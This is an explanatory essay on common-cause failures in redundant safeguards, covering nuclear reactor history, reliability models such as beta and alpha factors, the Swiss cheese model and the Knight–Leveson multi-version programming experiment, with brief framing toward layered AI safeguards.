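# Common-cause failures: how redundant safeguards fail together, from nuclear plants to AI

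## What redundancy promises and how a shared cause breaks it

Redundancy means having more than one way to do a job, so that the job still gets done if one way fails. Hospitals keep generators in case the mains supply fails, and nuclear plants have several pumps to cool one reactor core. A safeguard is any physical, procedural or software measure that prevents or limits harm. A common-cause failure occurs when one shared cause makes two or more redundant safeguards fail at about the same time. Reactor engineers began working on the problem in the late 1960s. It has since appeared in aircraft, software and cloud computing, and AI developers now face it too.

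Suppose that two safeguards, A and B, protect people from a hazard, and that each misses 1 case in 100. If their failures are independent, both miss only 1 case in 10,000. Redundancy can then make two mediocre devices as reliable as one superb device that nobody knows how to build. Now suppose instead that B misses 1 in 5 of the cases that A misses. Both then miss 1 case in 500, twenty times as often as if their failures were independent.

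One formula gives both results:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Here P(A) is the probability that safeguard A misses, and P(B given A) is the probability that B misses when A has missed. Two safeguards are statistically independent if the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. P(B given A) then equals P(B), and the probability that both miss is 1/100 times 1/100. Without independence, the second factor is 1/5 instead. Reliability engineers call this increase positive dependence. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, classes common-cause failures as a form of it. Dependence can also be negative, when B is good at the cases A is bad at, and then both miss less often than 1 time in 10,000.

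B's overall miss rate is the same whether or not its misses are linked to A's. In 10,000 cases, A misses 100. If the misses are linked, B might miss 20 of those 100 and 80 of the other 9,900, which still adds up to the expected 100 misses in 10,000. Somebody who tests the two safeguards separately will find that each misses 1 in 100 cases, but not that B misses 1 in 5 of the cases A misses.

Adding more safeguards does not necessarily help either. If A and B run off one power supply, and that supply is dead on 1 occasion in 500, then ten safeguards on the same supply will still all fail at least 1 time in 500. The independent part of the risk shrinks towards nothing with each addition, while the shared part stays where it was. (Reactor engineers later gave the shared part a number, the beta factor: the fraction of a component's failures that they assume will strike all its redundant copies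 at once.)

### Layers, channels and defense in depth

Redundant safeguards can be arranged as channels or layers. Channels are parallel units that do the same job, such as four backup generators. Layers are different safeguards that a failure must get past in turn before it causes harm. *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public* (Drouin, 2016), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives roughly these layers for a reactor: flood-tight doors and earthquake-resistant buildings keep the reactor stable, emergency pumps cool the core if something disturbs the reactor anyway, a leak-tight containment holds in any radioactive material, and emergency plans protect the public if some escapes. The emergency pumps are channels within one of these layers. A shared cause may disable all the channels in one layer or, worse, affect several layers.

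Defense in depth is the policy of relying on several layers of protection without trusting any one of them alone. US nuclear officials had applied this originally military idea to reactors by 1957, when a government report said that even the destruction of a reactor core would not endanger the public unless two additional lines of defense also failed. That reassurance rests on the number of lines, which doesn't show whether one event could breach them all. The current US wording is stricter. The definition in eCFR's *§ 53.020 Definitions*, part of the federal rules for nuclear plants published in March 2026, calls for "two or more independent and redundant layers of defense". Read literally, this excludes two layers that the same flood would disable.

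Drouin distinguishes three properties that people tend to confuse, using pumps as an example. Redundancy is having several pumps instead of one. Independence is giving them separate piping and compartments. Diversity is deliberately making them different, with some running on electric motors and others on steam. Three identical pumps side by side in one room are redundant, but they are neither independent nor diverse.

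Redundant parts are not necessarily independent, though it is easy to assume they are. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, an NRC history by Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016), compares a ship that has four reasonably reliable engines with a ship that has one. The review argues that the four-engine ship is less likely to lose all its engines, however much effort goes into making the single engine reliable. This is true if the engines fail separately. But four engines drawing on one tank of contaminated fuel will stop together, while a ship with a single excellent engine and clean fuel will keep running. The review also recommends mixing engine types, nuclear steam and diesel, which would protect against the bad fuel but not against, say, a crew that neglects both.

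### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known picture of defense in depth comes from the psychologist James Reason. His *British Medical Journal* article *Human error* (Reason, 2000) compares each layer of defense to a slice of Swiss cheese, whose holes are weaknesses. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because the next slice stops the hazard. An accident happens when the holes in many slices momentarily line up. Unlike the holes in real cheese, these keep opening, shutting and moving.

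*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the origin of the Swiss cheese model. In 1987 John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, drew overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub, and James Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, an air-safety investigator in Australia, suggested the comparison to Swiss cheese a few years later. The model therefore came directly from reactor practice, and it kept the reactor engineers' blind spot about shared causes of failure as well as their layers of defense.

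The picture doesn't show why the holes line up, so alignment looks like bad luck. Many readers have taken it that way. Perneger, in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, summarises the model as one in which holes open and close at random, and harm follows when they all align. If that were the whole story, one could calculate the chance of harm by multiplying together each barrier's probability of failure. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson complained in 2011, in a passage that Larouzee and Le Coze quote, that the model assumes the barriers are independent.

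*Swiss Cheese Model*, a page by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), gives an example from surgery where the assumption fails. Three checks guard against operating on the wrong side of a patient: the labels on the X-ray film, a mark the surgeon makes on the patient's body when they first meet, and a last look at the records and the mark in the operating room. In an emergency, a hurried technician can mislabel the film. If the patient is unconscious, the marking may be rushed or skipped. The surgeon may first see the patient in the operating room, with no time to go through the records. Haste weakens all three checks at once, so the chance that they all fail is much higher than the product of their separate failure probabilities. AHRQ gives no count of such cases but calls them distressingly common.

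The text of Reason's article accounts for shared causes better than the drawing does. It traces many holes to "latent conditions", the lasting results of decisions by designers, builders and managers, which can lie dormant for years. A single decision to understaff a hospital can weaken every check that needs an unhurried person. The article also mentions Chernobyl, where a single crew with a single purpose made a series of holes by switching off one safety system after another.

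Reason's earlier diagrams had shown some of this. Larouzee and Le Coze point to a 1993 version with a separate arrow running from management decisions straight to the barriers. Perneger notes that the famous 2000 drawing left out the causal pathways that a 1997 version had included.

The model affects what people think of doing, even if it is only a teaching aid. Larouzee and Le Coze defend it on roughly those grounds. They say it gives people from different trades something to discuss, and that Reason never meant it as a scientific model that an experiment could refute. Perneger asked 85 volunteers, mostly health-care quality specialists who said they knew the model well, how one could use it to make care safer. The questionnaire offered five answers, which did not include finding out what had made the holes. Respondents could pick more than one, and 76 chose plugging a hole and 27 chose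 adding a slice.

### Root causes and coupling factors

Rausand and Lundteigen split the shared cause of a common-cause failure into a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the most basic cause of the failure, and correcting it would prevent this failure and similar ones. The coupling factor is what exposes several safeguards to the same cause.

In one example, two sensors that monitor for dangerous pressure read it through the same small opening, or tap. Solid material plugs the tap, so neither sensor can measure the pressure. The root cause is the solid material, and the coupling factor is the shared tap. If each sensor had its own tap, the same material would have disabled only one of them. Both sensors could also fail because someone calibrated them badly. The root cause is then the calibration error, and the coupling factor is the person or faulty instruction common to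 both calibrations.

Root causes and coupling need different remedies. Cleaner fluid or better training addresses the root cause, which reduces single failures as well as joint ones. Separate taps and technicians reduce the coupling. They may not make either sensor more reliable, and they can add a few parts and a little complexity, but they keep one mistake from affecting both sensors.

An inspector can also often find a coupling factor without knowing any root cause, which becomes important when hazards are hard to foresee. Rausand and Lundteigen list the usual coupling factors: the same design, hardware, software, installers, maintenance staff, procedures, environment and location. Anyone can see that two generators stand in the same basement, and operators can move one upstairs without knowing whether the trouble will be water, fire or a burst steam pipe.

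### Common cause, cascade and coincidence

Not every double failure has a shared cause. In a common-cause failure, one event disables both safeguards, as when a power cut in the night stops two plug-in alarm clocks from ringing. In a cascade, one failure triggers the next, as when one handle of a shopping bag tears and the other then tears under the full weight. In a coincidence, the failures are unrelated, as when a couple have a house key each and she loses hers on the same afternoon that his snaps in a car door. Multiplying the probabilities of the two failures correctly predicts how often such a coincidence will happen.

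Extra copies help when failures coincide by chance, so the couple should leave a third key with a neighbour. The traveller needed a clock with a battery, because a third clock on the same circuit would have failed with the others. The bag needed handles that could each bear the full load alone. P(B given A) is high for both the bag and the clocks, so telling the two cases apart requires looking at how the failures happened.

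Rausand and Lundteigen report that after almost five decades of analysis there is still no generally accepted definition of a common-cause failure. Most definitions require a shared cause, and a 1980 definition by Smith and Watson, which their slides call perhaps the most comprehensive, explicitly excludes cascades. Definitions differ on how close together the failures must be and on whether the whole system must go down. A 2004 nuclear-industry definition requires failures that overlap or fall within a short interval, while NASA's 2002 definition includes any within the same mission. If bad fuel stops two of a plant's four generators and the other two carry the load, the event is a common-cause failure under the nuclear definition but not under IEC 61508, the international standard for safety electronics, because the system as a whole kept working. Two careful people can therefore count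 different numbers of common-cause failures in the same maintenance records. Older texts also use the term "common-mode failure", sometimes for the same thing and sometimes for a narrower class.

### Why generic safeguards lean on independence

Some safeguards protect against a particular hazard, as a sea wall protects against waves up to a certain height. An engineer with a list of hazards can check which safeguards would survive each one. Generic safeguards are meant to work whatever the hazard turns out to be. Examples include backup power, reactor containment, and output monitoring, in which software or people check what an AI system produces before it does damage.

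Designers choose generic safeguards because they cannot list every possible accident. Drouin says that knowledge is imperfect and that the unexpected may occur even after engineers have planned for every accident they can think of. In the NRC's *Use of Defense in Depth in Risk-Informing NMSS Activities*, the agency's safety advisers summed up this concern as "what if we are wrong?" They described defense in depth as mainly a response to the uncertainty that risk assessments leave unquantified.

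Designers cannot check a hazard they have not listed against each safeguard, so they have to argue from probabilities. They reason that an unforeseen hazard will probably not defeat the containment and will probably not defeat the backup power, so it is very unlikely to defeat both. This multiplies the two probabilities of failure, which is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Whether they do depends on which hazards occur and how each one affects both safeguards, and nobody can list all those hazards in advance. The argument is therefore weakest for unforeseen hazards, which are the reason designers wanted generic safeguards.

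Such safeguards are still useful. A backup generator will keep a hospital running through most power cuts, whatever the cause. People can also search for coupling factors without a list of hazards, but they will find only the ones they think to look for. The owners of Fukushima Daiichi learned this in 2011, when one flood reached many backups.

There is also no settled way to tell when the layers are enough. Drouin and colleagues reviewed about sixty years of nuclear documents and found that most give no criteria for deciding this. Those that do rely mainly on calculated risk. But according to one statement they collected, risk information can clarify known uncertainties, not unknown ones. An engineer who follows such guidance is therefore using a risk calculation to judge layers that are supposed to cover what the calculation misses.

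AI developers now also layer their safeguards, for much the same reason. Nobody can list everything that a general-purpose AI system might do wrong. How vulnerable are those safeguards to a shared cause that nobody foresaw, and what can anyone justifiably claim about them?

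## Reactor engineers learn to measure shared causes, 1969 to 1988

A reactor's last resort in an emergency is the scram, a rapid insertion of control rods that stops the chain reaction. In the 1960s, many engineers thought a scram was very unlikely to fail because its equipment was redundant, and multiplying the failure probabilities of the redundant parts gave a tiny number. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and Chauncey Starr, a dean of engineering, told the public that a serious reactor accident was about as likely as an airliner crashing into Yankee Stadium during a World Series game. Lochbaum recounts this in *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* (2018), a history for the Union of Concerned Scientists.

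Stephen Hanauer, who sat on the government's reactor safety committee, was less confident. In 1966 and 1967 he argued that a plant should not use the same instruments to run the reactor and to protect it. An experimental reactor in Idaho had shared instruments in this way in 1958, and their failure caused an accident.

### Epler's warning

In February 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the same committee, pointed out that a common cause could disable the whole protection system, so that the rods would not go in at all. Samanta and Mitra (1981), in *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration*, credit Epler with the first article on dependent failures. After doing simple sums that included such failures, Epler had "serious doubts as to the usefulness" of calculations that covered only random events. If shared causes make up nearly all of the risk, estimating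 the random part more carefully does little to improve the estimate of the total.

The regulator responded in 1973 by setting a target of less than a 1 in 10 million chance per reactor per year that a failed scram would seriously harm people off the site. Nobody had a way to tell whether a reactor met it. Some engineers put the chance for existing designs as high as 1 in 1,000, others put it well below the target, and they argued for the rest of the decade. Scrams had already failed at Kahl in Germany in 1963 and at Hanford in Washington State in 1970. According to Lochbaum, a 1977 article in the electricity industry's research journal suggested leaving such failures out of the statistics.

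Then two more plants had scram failures of the kind Epler had described. In June 1980 operators at Unit 3 of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama pressed the scram buttons, and 76 of the 185 control rods stopped partway. It took four attempts and nearly 15 minutes to get them all in. Each rod had its own hydraulic piston, but half of the pistons vented their water into the same pipe and tank, and something had probably blocked the flow. In February 1983, at the Salem plant in New Jersey, two circuit breakers failed to open on an automatic scram signal, and three days later they failed again. Opening either breaker would have dropped the rods, but the same bad maintenance had turned the lubricating oil in both into something like glue. Operators shut the reactor down by hand each time, and after the first failure they restarted it without noticing that the breakers had not worked.

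### The Browns Ferry fire

The best-known common-cause failure of the period happened at the same Alabama plant five years before the stuck rods. On March 22, 1975, workers were resealing a hole in the wall between the Unit 1 reactor building and the cable spreading room after running extra cables through it. According to the NRC's 1975 bulletin *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant*, they checked the temporary seal for leaks by holding a candle to it and watching the flame. The plant kept the air pressure slightly higher on the spreading-room side, so a leak would pull the flame towards the hole. The polyurethane seal caught fire.

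The spreading room lay directly below the control room that Units 1 and 2 shared. Cables from the switches, gauges and alarms came down through the control room floor and fanned out to the rest of the plant. Power and control cables for the safety systems ran so close to those for their backups that one fire damaged both, as Lochbaum describes in *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (2016).

The NRC's *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry* gives the sequence for Unit 1. The fire began at about 12:20, and some 20 minutes later the controls and instruments for emergency core cooling began behaving oddly. Operators scrammed the reactor at 12:51. Three minutes later they lost electrical boards that powered cooling systems. At 1:00 the main steam valves closed by themselves, so steam could no longer reach the condenser or the turbine that drove the feedwater pumps. Lochbaum writes in *Fire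 at the Nuclear Plant* (2015) that the fire burned for more than six hours and destroyed thousands of cables. Unit 1 lost all of its emergency core cooling systems and Unit 2 lost most of them.

The Unit 1 core still needed water because nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. Operators opened relief valves to release steam until the pressure was low enough for the condensate booster pumps to push water in. These pumps belong to the ordinary power-generating side of the plant, and nobody had counted them as emergency cooling. A pump that normally serves the control rod drives also supplied some water. Partly by luck, the booster pumps and the control rod drive pump still had power and working controls.

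Each emergency pump could have passed a test on the morning of the Browns Ferry fire, because a pump test does not examine the route of the cables, which was the coupling factor. The NRC chose Hanauer to chair the review, *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (Collins, Levine and colleagues, 1976), and new fire rules followed.

### The Reactor Safety Study guesses the middle

Seven months after the fire, the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, usually known as WASH-1400. It was a landmark attempt to calculate the risk from commercial reactors, and its analysts had to account for dependence between failures. The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure*, from 2018, quotes their broad definition of a "common-mode failure", in which the single cause could be a shared property, process, environment or outside event.

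The analysts had almost no data on common-cause failures, so they estimated probabilities from upper and lower bounds. The NRC's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975), together with the appendix that follows it, gives the example of two sets of amplifiers. A technician has a 0.001 probability of miscalibrating each set. The probability of miscalibrating both is 0.001 × 0.001, or 0.000001, if the errors are independent, and 0.001 if the first error guarantees the second. The true value lies between these bounds. With no strong reason to favor either one, the analysts took the geometric midpoint, the square root of the product of the two bounds, which is about 0.00003.

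This is a guess, though it is better than assuming independence. With a midpoint of 0.00003, the second set fails in about 3% of the cases where the first has failed. If each set had a failure probability of 0.0001 instead, the same method would give 1%. The method therefore treats more reliable components as more independent of each other, an effect nobody had measured. According to Samanta and Mitra, Lewis and colleagues, who reviewed the study, complained that the midpoint was arbitrary and that the lower bound was often absurdly low, which lowered the estimate too.

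The study's analysts thought the crudeness mattered little. They wanted answers accurate to within about a factor of ten, and in many systems even the worst-case bound barely changed the total, because some single failure could already disable the system. The exceptions were mostly human errors, environmental changes and outside events. Samanta and Mitra give an example from the study. After a monthly test, an operator following the same procedure at each auxiliary feedwater pump repeats the same mistake and leaves all the discharge valves closed. If a small coolant leak then occurs and nobody steps in, the calculated probability of a core melt is 1.

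The appendix also contains a more principled formula, which played only a minor part in the study:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + Σ P(M) × P(A and B given M)

The first term covers independent failures. The sum covers every shared mechanism M, such as a fire or a bad calibration procedure. For each one, it multiplies the probability that M occurs by the chance that M defeats both safeguards. The formula is at least approximately right, but an analyst must be able to list the mechanisms to use it.

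### Fleming's beta factor

Karl Fleming, who worked on gas-cooled reactors at General Atomic, found a way round the list in the mid-1970s. Fleming divided a component's failure rate λ into an independent part and a part due to shared causes:

λ = λ(independent) + λ(shared)

The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a component's failure rate that comes from shared causes, or λ(shared)/λ. An analyst needs only λ and β, and can take both from maintenance records without knowing what the next shared cause will be.

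The same division works for a probability of failure on demand, the chance that a safeguard does not work when called upon. Let this be p for each of n backup generators. A shared failure, with probability βp, takes out all of them. Otherwise each has to fail for its own reasons, with probability (1 − β)p. Adding the two routes gives, very nearly:

P(all n fail) = βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

If three generators each fail 2 times in 100 and their failures are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000008. If β is 0.05, a shared cause disables all three with probability 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, and separate failures disable all three with probability 0.019 cubed, about 0.000007. The total is 0.001007, about 126 times the probability if all failures were independent.

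| Generators | All fail, if independent | All fail, with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.00136 |
| 3 | 0.000008 | 0.001007 |
| 4 | 0.00000016 | 0.0010001 |

The second generator is well worth buying. The fourth reduces the risk by less than 1%, because the calculated risk cannot fall below βp however many generators there are. If separating the fuel supplies or the maintenance crews halved β, it would roughly halve the risk. The Reactor Safety Study's midpoint has no such minimum, so with the same numbers the fourth generator would appear to cut the risk sevenfold.

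Fleming and a colleague, Raabe, estimated β for six types of component and found values clustered between 0.1 and 0.2. They suggested that β might be a more fundamental measure than the rate of shared failures itself. Samanta and Mitra collect other specialists' objections. Edwards and Watson asked why shared and independent failures should keep a fixed ratio when nobody had shown that they were alike. If a plant buys generators with better bearings and independent failures fall by half, a model with the same β also halves the predicted shared failures, although better bearings don't prevent failures from contaminated fuel. George Apostolakis called the claim that β was fundamental "not acceptable" and argued that the derivation, which uses rates, did not strictly cover failures on demand. Analysts kept using β for those failures because the alternative was often to multiply the individual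 failure probabilities as if the failures were independent.

### Counting how many fail

The beta factor also treats every shared failure as total, although bad fuel may stop only two of three generators. This fault is easier to fix. The Multiple Greek Letter model, which came next, adds a parameter for each further copy. β is now the probability that the cause of one copy's failure also disables at least one other. γ is the probability that a cause that disables at least two copies disables at least three, and δ is the probability that a cause that disables at least three disables at least four. For three generators, the probability that one shared cause stops them all is βγp.

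The alpha-factor model, which Mosleh and Siu proposed in 1987, starts from counts of events. For a group of m redundant components,

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

where nₖ is the number of failure events in which exactly k components failed. Each αₖ is therefore the share of events that took out k components at once. O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, give the conversion back to probabilities. The chance that a shared cause fails one particular set of k components is αₖp, divided by the number of such sets that any one component belongs to. (This version suits a plant that tests its components in turn. Testing them all together calls for a different formula.)

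Suppose that groups of three generators have had 100 failure events, of which 95 stopped one generator, 3 stopped two and 2 stopped all three. Then α₃ is 0.02, and with p at 0.02 a shared cause stops all three with probability 0.0004. Adding the cases where a pair fails together and the third fails separately brings the total to about 0.00042. The beta-factor model treats all five multiple failures as losses of all three generators, so β is 0.05 and the result is 0.001, more than twice as high. But the beta-factor estimate is too low if the plant needs two working generators, because losing any two is then a disaster. The probability of that from shared causes is 0.0013 with alpha factors and 0.001 with beta. The Greek-letter model, with β at 0.05 and γ at 0.4, gives the same results as the alpha factors.

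That agreement is typical. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) cites European and Scandinavian exercises showing that the choice of model mattered little if analysts used consistent data. By the late 1980s, deciding what to count was harder than choosing a model.

### The 1988 procedure

The NRC and the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, tried to settle that with a joint manual, NUREG/CR-4780. Fleming and Ali Mosleh were among those who wrote it, and it appeared in two volumes, with dates of 1988 and 1989. The second, Pickard, Lowe, and Garrick's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, summarises four stages:

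1. Build a logic model of the plant, showing which combinations of component failures disable each system.
2. Pick out the groups of components that a shared cause could plausibly disable together.
3. Add a common-cause event to the model for each group, choose a probability model such as alpha factors, and estimate its parameters from past events.
4. Calculate the result, and test how far it depends on the assumptions.

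In the second stage, analysts keep the work manageable by looking for similar designs, locations, manufacturers and maintenance procedures. They may also give every group a deliberately high beta factor, such as 0.1, to see which groups then matter. The IAEA guide lists motor-operated valves, pumps, diesel generators and batteries among the equipment that always deserves a close look.

The same guide says that analysts normally treat fully diverse components as immune to common-cause failure, but it warns them to check for identical parts inside. One of its examples shows how this assumption can mislead. The auxiliary feedwater system at the Surry plant in Virginia had two pumps driven by electric motors and one driven by a steam turbine, a standard form of diversity. Analysts found that steam leaking back into the system could stop all three, and they added this mechanism to the plant model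 by hand.

Surry also illustrates the manual's definition of a common-cause failure, which is narrower than the everyday one. It covers only dependent failures whose causes the analyst has not already put into the plant model. Once steam binding has its own entry in the model, the alpha factors need to cover only the remaining dependent failures.

### What the US database records

The figures for the third stage come mainly from a database that Idaho National Laboratory maintains for the NRC. The lab's analysts read plants' failure reports and assign each event one of 16 cause codes and one of 11 coupling factors. The cause codes fall into five groups. "Component" covers wear and internal faults, "design" includes manufacturing and installation errors, and "environment" includes heat, smoke and debris in the water. "Human" includes slips and bad procedures, and "other" includes unknown causes.

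Cause codes give limited information because the database has room for only one cause per failure, usually the proximate one. In an NRC example, a pump fails because steam from a leak in the room has made its control cabinet damp. The steam got in because maintenance staff had not sealed the cabinet door properly, but the database would usually list only the humidity. Plant reports often don't identify the root cause either. Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, found events that had one code in the common-cause record and another in the records of the individual failures. They also doubt that "wear" is a real explanation. Plants are supposed to replace parts before they wear out, so a worn part may well be the result of a maintenance failure.

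Wishart and colleagues cite a tabulation of 434 common-cause events from 1997 to 2020. Most causes acted through several coupling factors, and each coupling factor transmitted the effects of several causes.

The shared fraction for diesel generators now looks much smaller than Fleming's early values. Analysts start with an estimate, called a prior, and update it with data on the equipment in question. The generic prior for α₂, which covers all component types, is 0.0205 for a pair, so about 1 failure event in 49 disables both. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* that priors for generators are 40 to 70% below the generic ones, which would put α₂ for a pair of generators at very roughly 0.006 to 0.012. Using 0.01 as the beta factor in the three-generator example gives a joint failure probability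 of about 0.0002, which is still 26 times what it would be if the generators failed independently.

Common-cause failures have also become rarer. Ma and colleagues count 164 at US plants from 1997 to 2001, about 33 a year, and 13 from 2017 to 2020, about 3 a year. Failures that disabled a whole group fell from 25 to 2. This decline leaves statisticians with less and less data for their estimates, and Ma and colleagues expect that they will need a new method.

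### Causes that have never occurred

All these factors are ratios of counts of past events, so a kind of shared failure that has never happened has a count of zero. The prior keeps the estimate above zero, but it comes from other recorded failures.

A clean operating record proves little about rare causes of failure. If 100 reactors run for 24 years without a particular kind of event, the usual statistical rule lets engineers exclude, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1 in 800 per reactor per year. The 1973 target for failed scrams was more than ten thousand times stricter.

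Practitioners can answer part of this well, because a beta or alpha factor pools all the causes so far and can be used without naming the next one. If the last surprise was the wrong grease and the next is a bad batch of gaskets, the pooled figure will probably still work. The NRC's 2018 document makes a similar argument about poor management, which no plant model represents directly. In its example, a valve fails at a plant with badly controlled procedures because someone set a switch wrongly. Checking the same switch on the second valve does not show that the valve is sound, since the same sloppiness could have led someone to pack it wrongly. NRC analysts therefore keep the raised probability of a joint failure even when the second valve passes its test.

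But pooling works only if future surprises resemble past ones in how often they occur and how much they disable. Small, frequent causes may well do so, but there is much less reason to expect it of a rare event that hits a whole site. The database is also poorly suited to recording such an event, because it collects events reactor by reactor. Idaho's analysts plan a limited study of failures that cross from one reactor to another. The code for unknown causes, where surprises might be expected to appear, contains 2 common-cause events and about 438 independent failures. Wishart and colleagues attribute this difference to the coding, perhaps because analysts look harder for a cause when several components fail.

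Another response is to split the pool. Cause-specific alpha factors use the same formula within each of the five cause groups, so that an inspector who knows why one pump failed can ask how often that kind of cause spreads. The starting estimates in Ma and colleagues differ a good deal:

| Cause group | Chance of a shared failure, compared with the all-cause figure |
|---|---|
| Component | about 50% lower |
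| Design | about 40–80% higher |
| Environment | about 2–3 times higher |
| Human | up to about 25% lower |
| Other | about 80% lower |

Within the environment group, Wishart and colleagues give the code for extreme stress an α₂ of 0.219 for a pair of components, ten times the all-cause figure. When a sudden extreme in the surroundings, such as a rush of debris into the cooling-water intake, makes one component fail, the other fails too more than a fifth of the time. An analyst who used the all-cause figure for such an event would greatly underestimate the chance that both components fail.

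Wishart and colleagues conclude that such events do not belong in the common-cause statistics. They recommend that analysts model the hazard itself, with its own frequency, and then work out what it breaks, as they already do for earthquakes, fires and floods. This is the Reactor Safety Study's sum over mechanisms again, and it is the better method for a known hazard. It also explains why O'Connor says, in *The Danger of Common Cause Failure*, that the loss of backup power at Fukushima looks like a common-cause failure but would not count towards the estimates, because the plant model already included earthquakes.

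Analysts can miss or underestimate hazards when they model some explicitly and estimate the rest from statistics. The model accounts for a hazard only if somebody has listed it and judged its size correctly. If analysts also remove extreme events from the statistics, the total omits any hazard missing from the list and understates any hazard listed at less than its true strength. Keeping those events in the statistics would not measure their risk accurately either, but the total would at least partly reflect them.

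Splitting the data by cause does not fill the gap, because each estimate then rests on fewer events. About a quarter of the cause-specific estimates have an error factor above 20, meaning the plausible upper value is more than 20 times the middle one, and for 5% of them the error factor exceeds 10,000. Ma and colleagues prefer, for now, factors specific to the type of component, and say that no further research on cause-specific factors is planned. Wishart and colleagues would discard every estimate with an error factor above 20 and ask experts for a value where a model still needs one. The Reactor Safety Study did something similar with its two amplifiers in 1975.

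## Independently written programs fail on the same inputs, 1978 to 1997

Pumps and generators mostly fail because something happens to them: a bearing wears out, or debris gets into the fuel. A program doesn't wear out. It fails when it meets an input that its programmer handled wrongly, and it will usually fail on that input every time until somebody corrects the mistake. A second copy is therefore little help, since copying software also copies its dormant faults, as Avizienis points out in the journal *Informatica*. (Some bugs appear only when the computer happens to be in an unusual state. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, cite Tandem's fault-tolerant computers, which ran two loosely synchronised copies and survived 82% of the failures that software caused.)

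Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA, and Liming Chen proposed N-version programming in 1977 and reported an experiment with it in 1978. In this method, several teams write the same program from the same specification without talking to each other. The versions run on the same inputs, and a voter compares their outputs and passes on the majority's answer. With three versions, the system is right whenever at least two of them are. If each version fails on 1 input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about 3 inputs in a million.

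According to Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), some supporters of multi-version programming argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and someone even suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists. The Airbus A310 already used two programs to control its slats and flaps. Swedish railways used two for signalling around Gothenburg, where the lights turned red if the programs disagreed.

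Nobody had properly tested whether the versions would fail independently. In two earlier experiments, researchers had assumed that an output was correct if both versions agreed on it, which would hide the errors that the versions shared.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

John Knight at the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson at the University of California, Irvine, asked their students to write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read up to 100 simulated radar echoes, check 15 conditions (such as whether a set of echoes would fit inside a circle of a given radius), and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Nine students in Virginia and 18 in Irvine each finished a version. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the work with each other and answered their questions by email. An earlier experiment elsewhere had exposed ambiguities in the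 specification.

Each student got 15 sample inputs with the correct answers for debugging. Each program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 randomly generated cases. Knight and Leveson generated a different set for each program because using the same test for all of them might have filtered out the shared mistakes they were looking for.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests. Each run produced 241 yes-or-no results, and a version failed a case if it got any of them wrong or crashed. Since each case represented an unusual event on the radar, they estimated that a million cases equaled about twenty years of service.

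The programs were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. The worst failed 9,656 of the million tests, just under 1%. The average failure rate was about 0.0007.

But they failed together far too often. Two or more versions failed on the same input in 1,255 of the tests. Multiplying the individual failure rates, as independence allows, gives an expected figure of about 126. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it. The discrepancy grows with the number of versions involved:

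| Versions failing on the same input | Tests observed | Tests expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 551 | about 126 |
| 3 | 343 | about 0.4 |
| 4 or more | 361 | about 0.001 |

On two of the inputs, eight versions failed at once.

Some pairs of versions were barely independent. Version 7, from Virginia, failed on 71 inputs, and versions 12 and 14, both from Irvine, failed on every one of them. Version 12 failed on only 427 of the million inputs. In the notation used earlier for safeguards, with A as version 7 failing and B as version 12 failing, P(B) was about 0.0004 and P(B given A) was 1. A shared teacher or campus can't explain this, because the two groups worked at opposite ends of the country. In the preliminary analysis, every fault shared by several versions appeared in versions from both universities.

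### What the programmers got wrong

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 programs, and about half of them involved more than one version. The faults that affected only one version were mostly slips. One programmer forgot to set a function's result on one path through the code, so the function returned whatever was in memory. Another typed *i* instead of *j* as an index in a list of coordinates, and that version failed 1,297 times in the million tests.

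The faults that several programs shared were subtler. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is mathematically sound, but computers round numbers, and in borderline cases comparing the rounded cosines gave a different answer from comparing the angles. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer forgot that the angle the points make can be either 0 or 180 degrees. The specification was clear on both matters. Knight and Leveson thought the programmers knew too little about numerical analysis to avoid the first mistake and too little about geometry to avoid the second. They saw no obvious way to prevent mistakes like the second.

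They suggested two explanations for the high share of common faults. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. The students' questionnaires supported this, as their answers about which parts had given them most trouble were surprisingly alike. Alternatively, people may also make plenty of mistakes they don't share, but compilers and tests catch more of those. Both explanations could be true. If the second is, more testing may not remove the shared faults, because a programmer who forgets the 180-degree case is unlikely to write a test for it.

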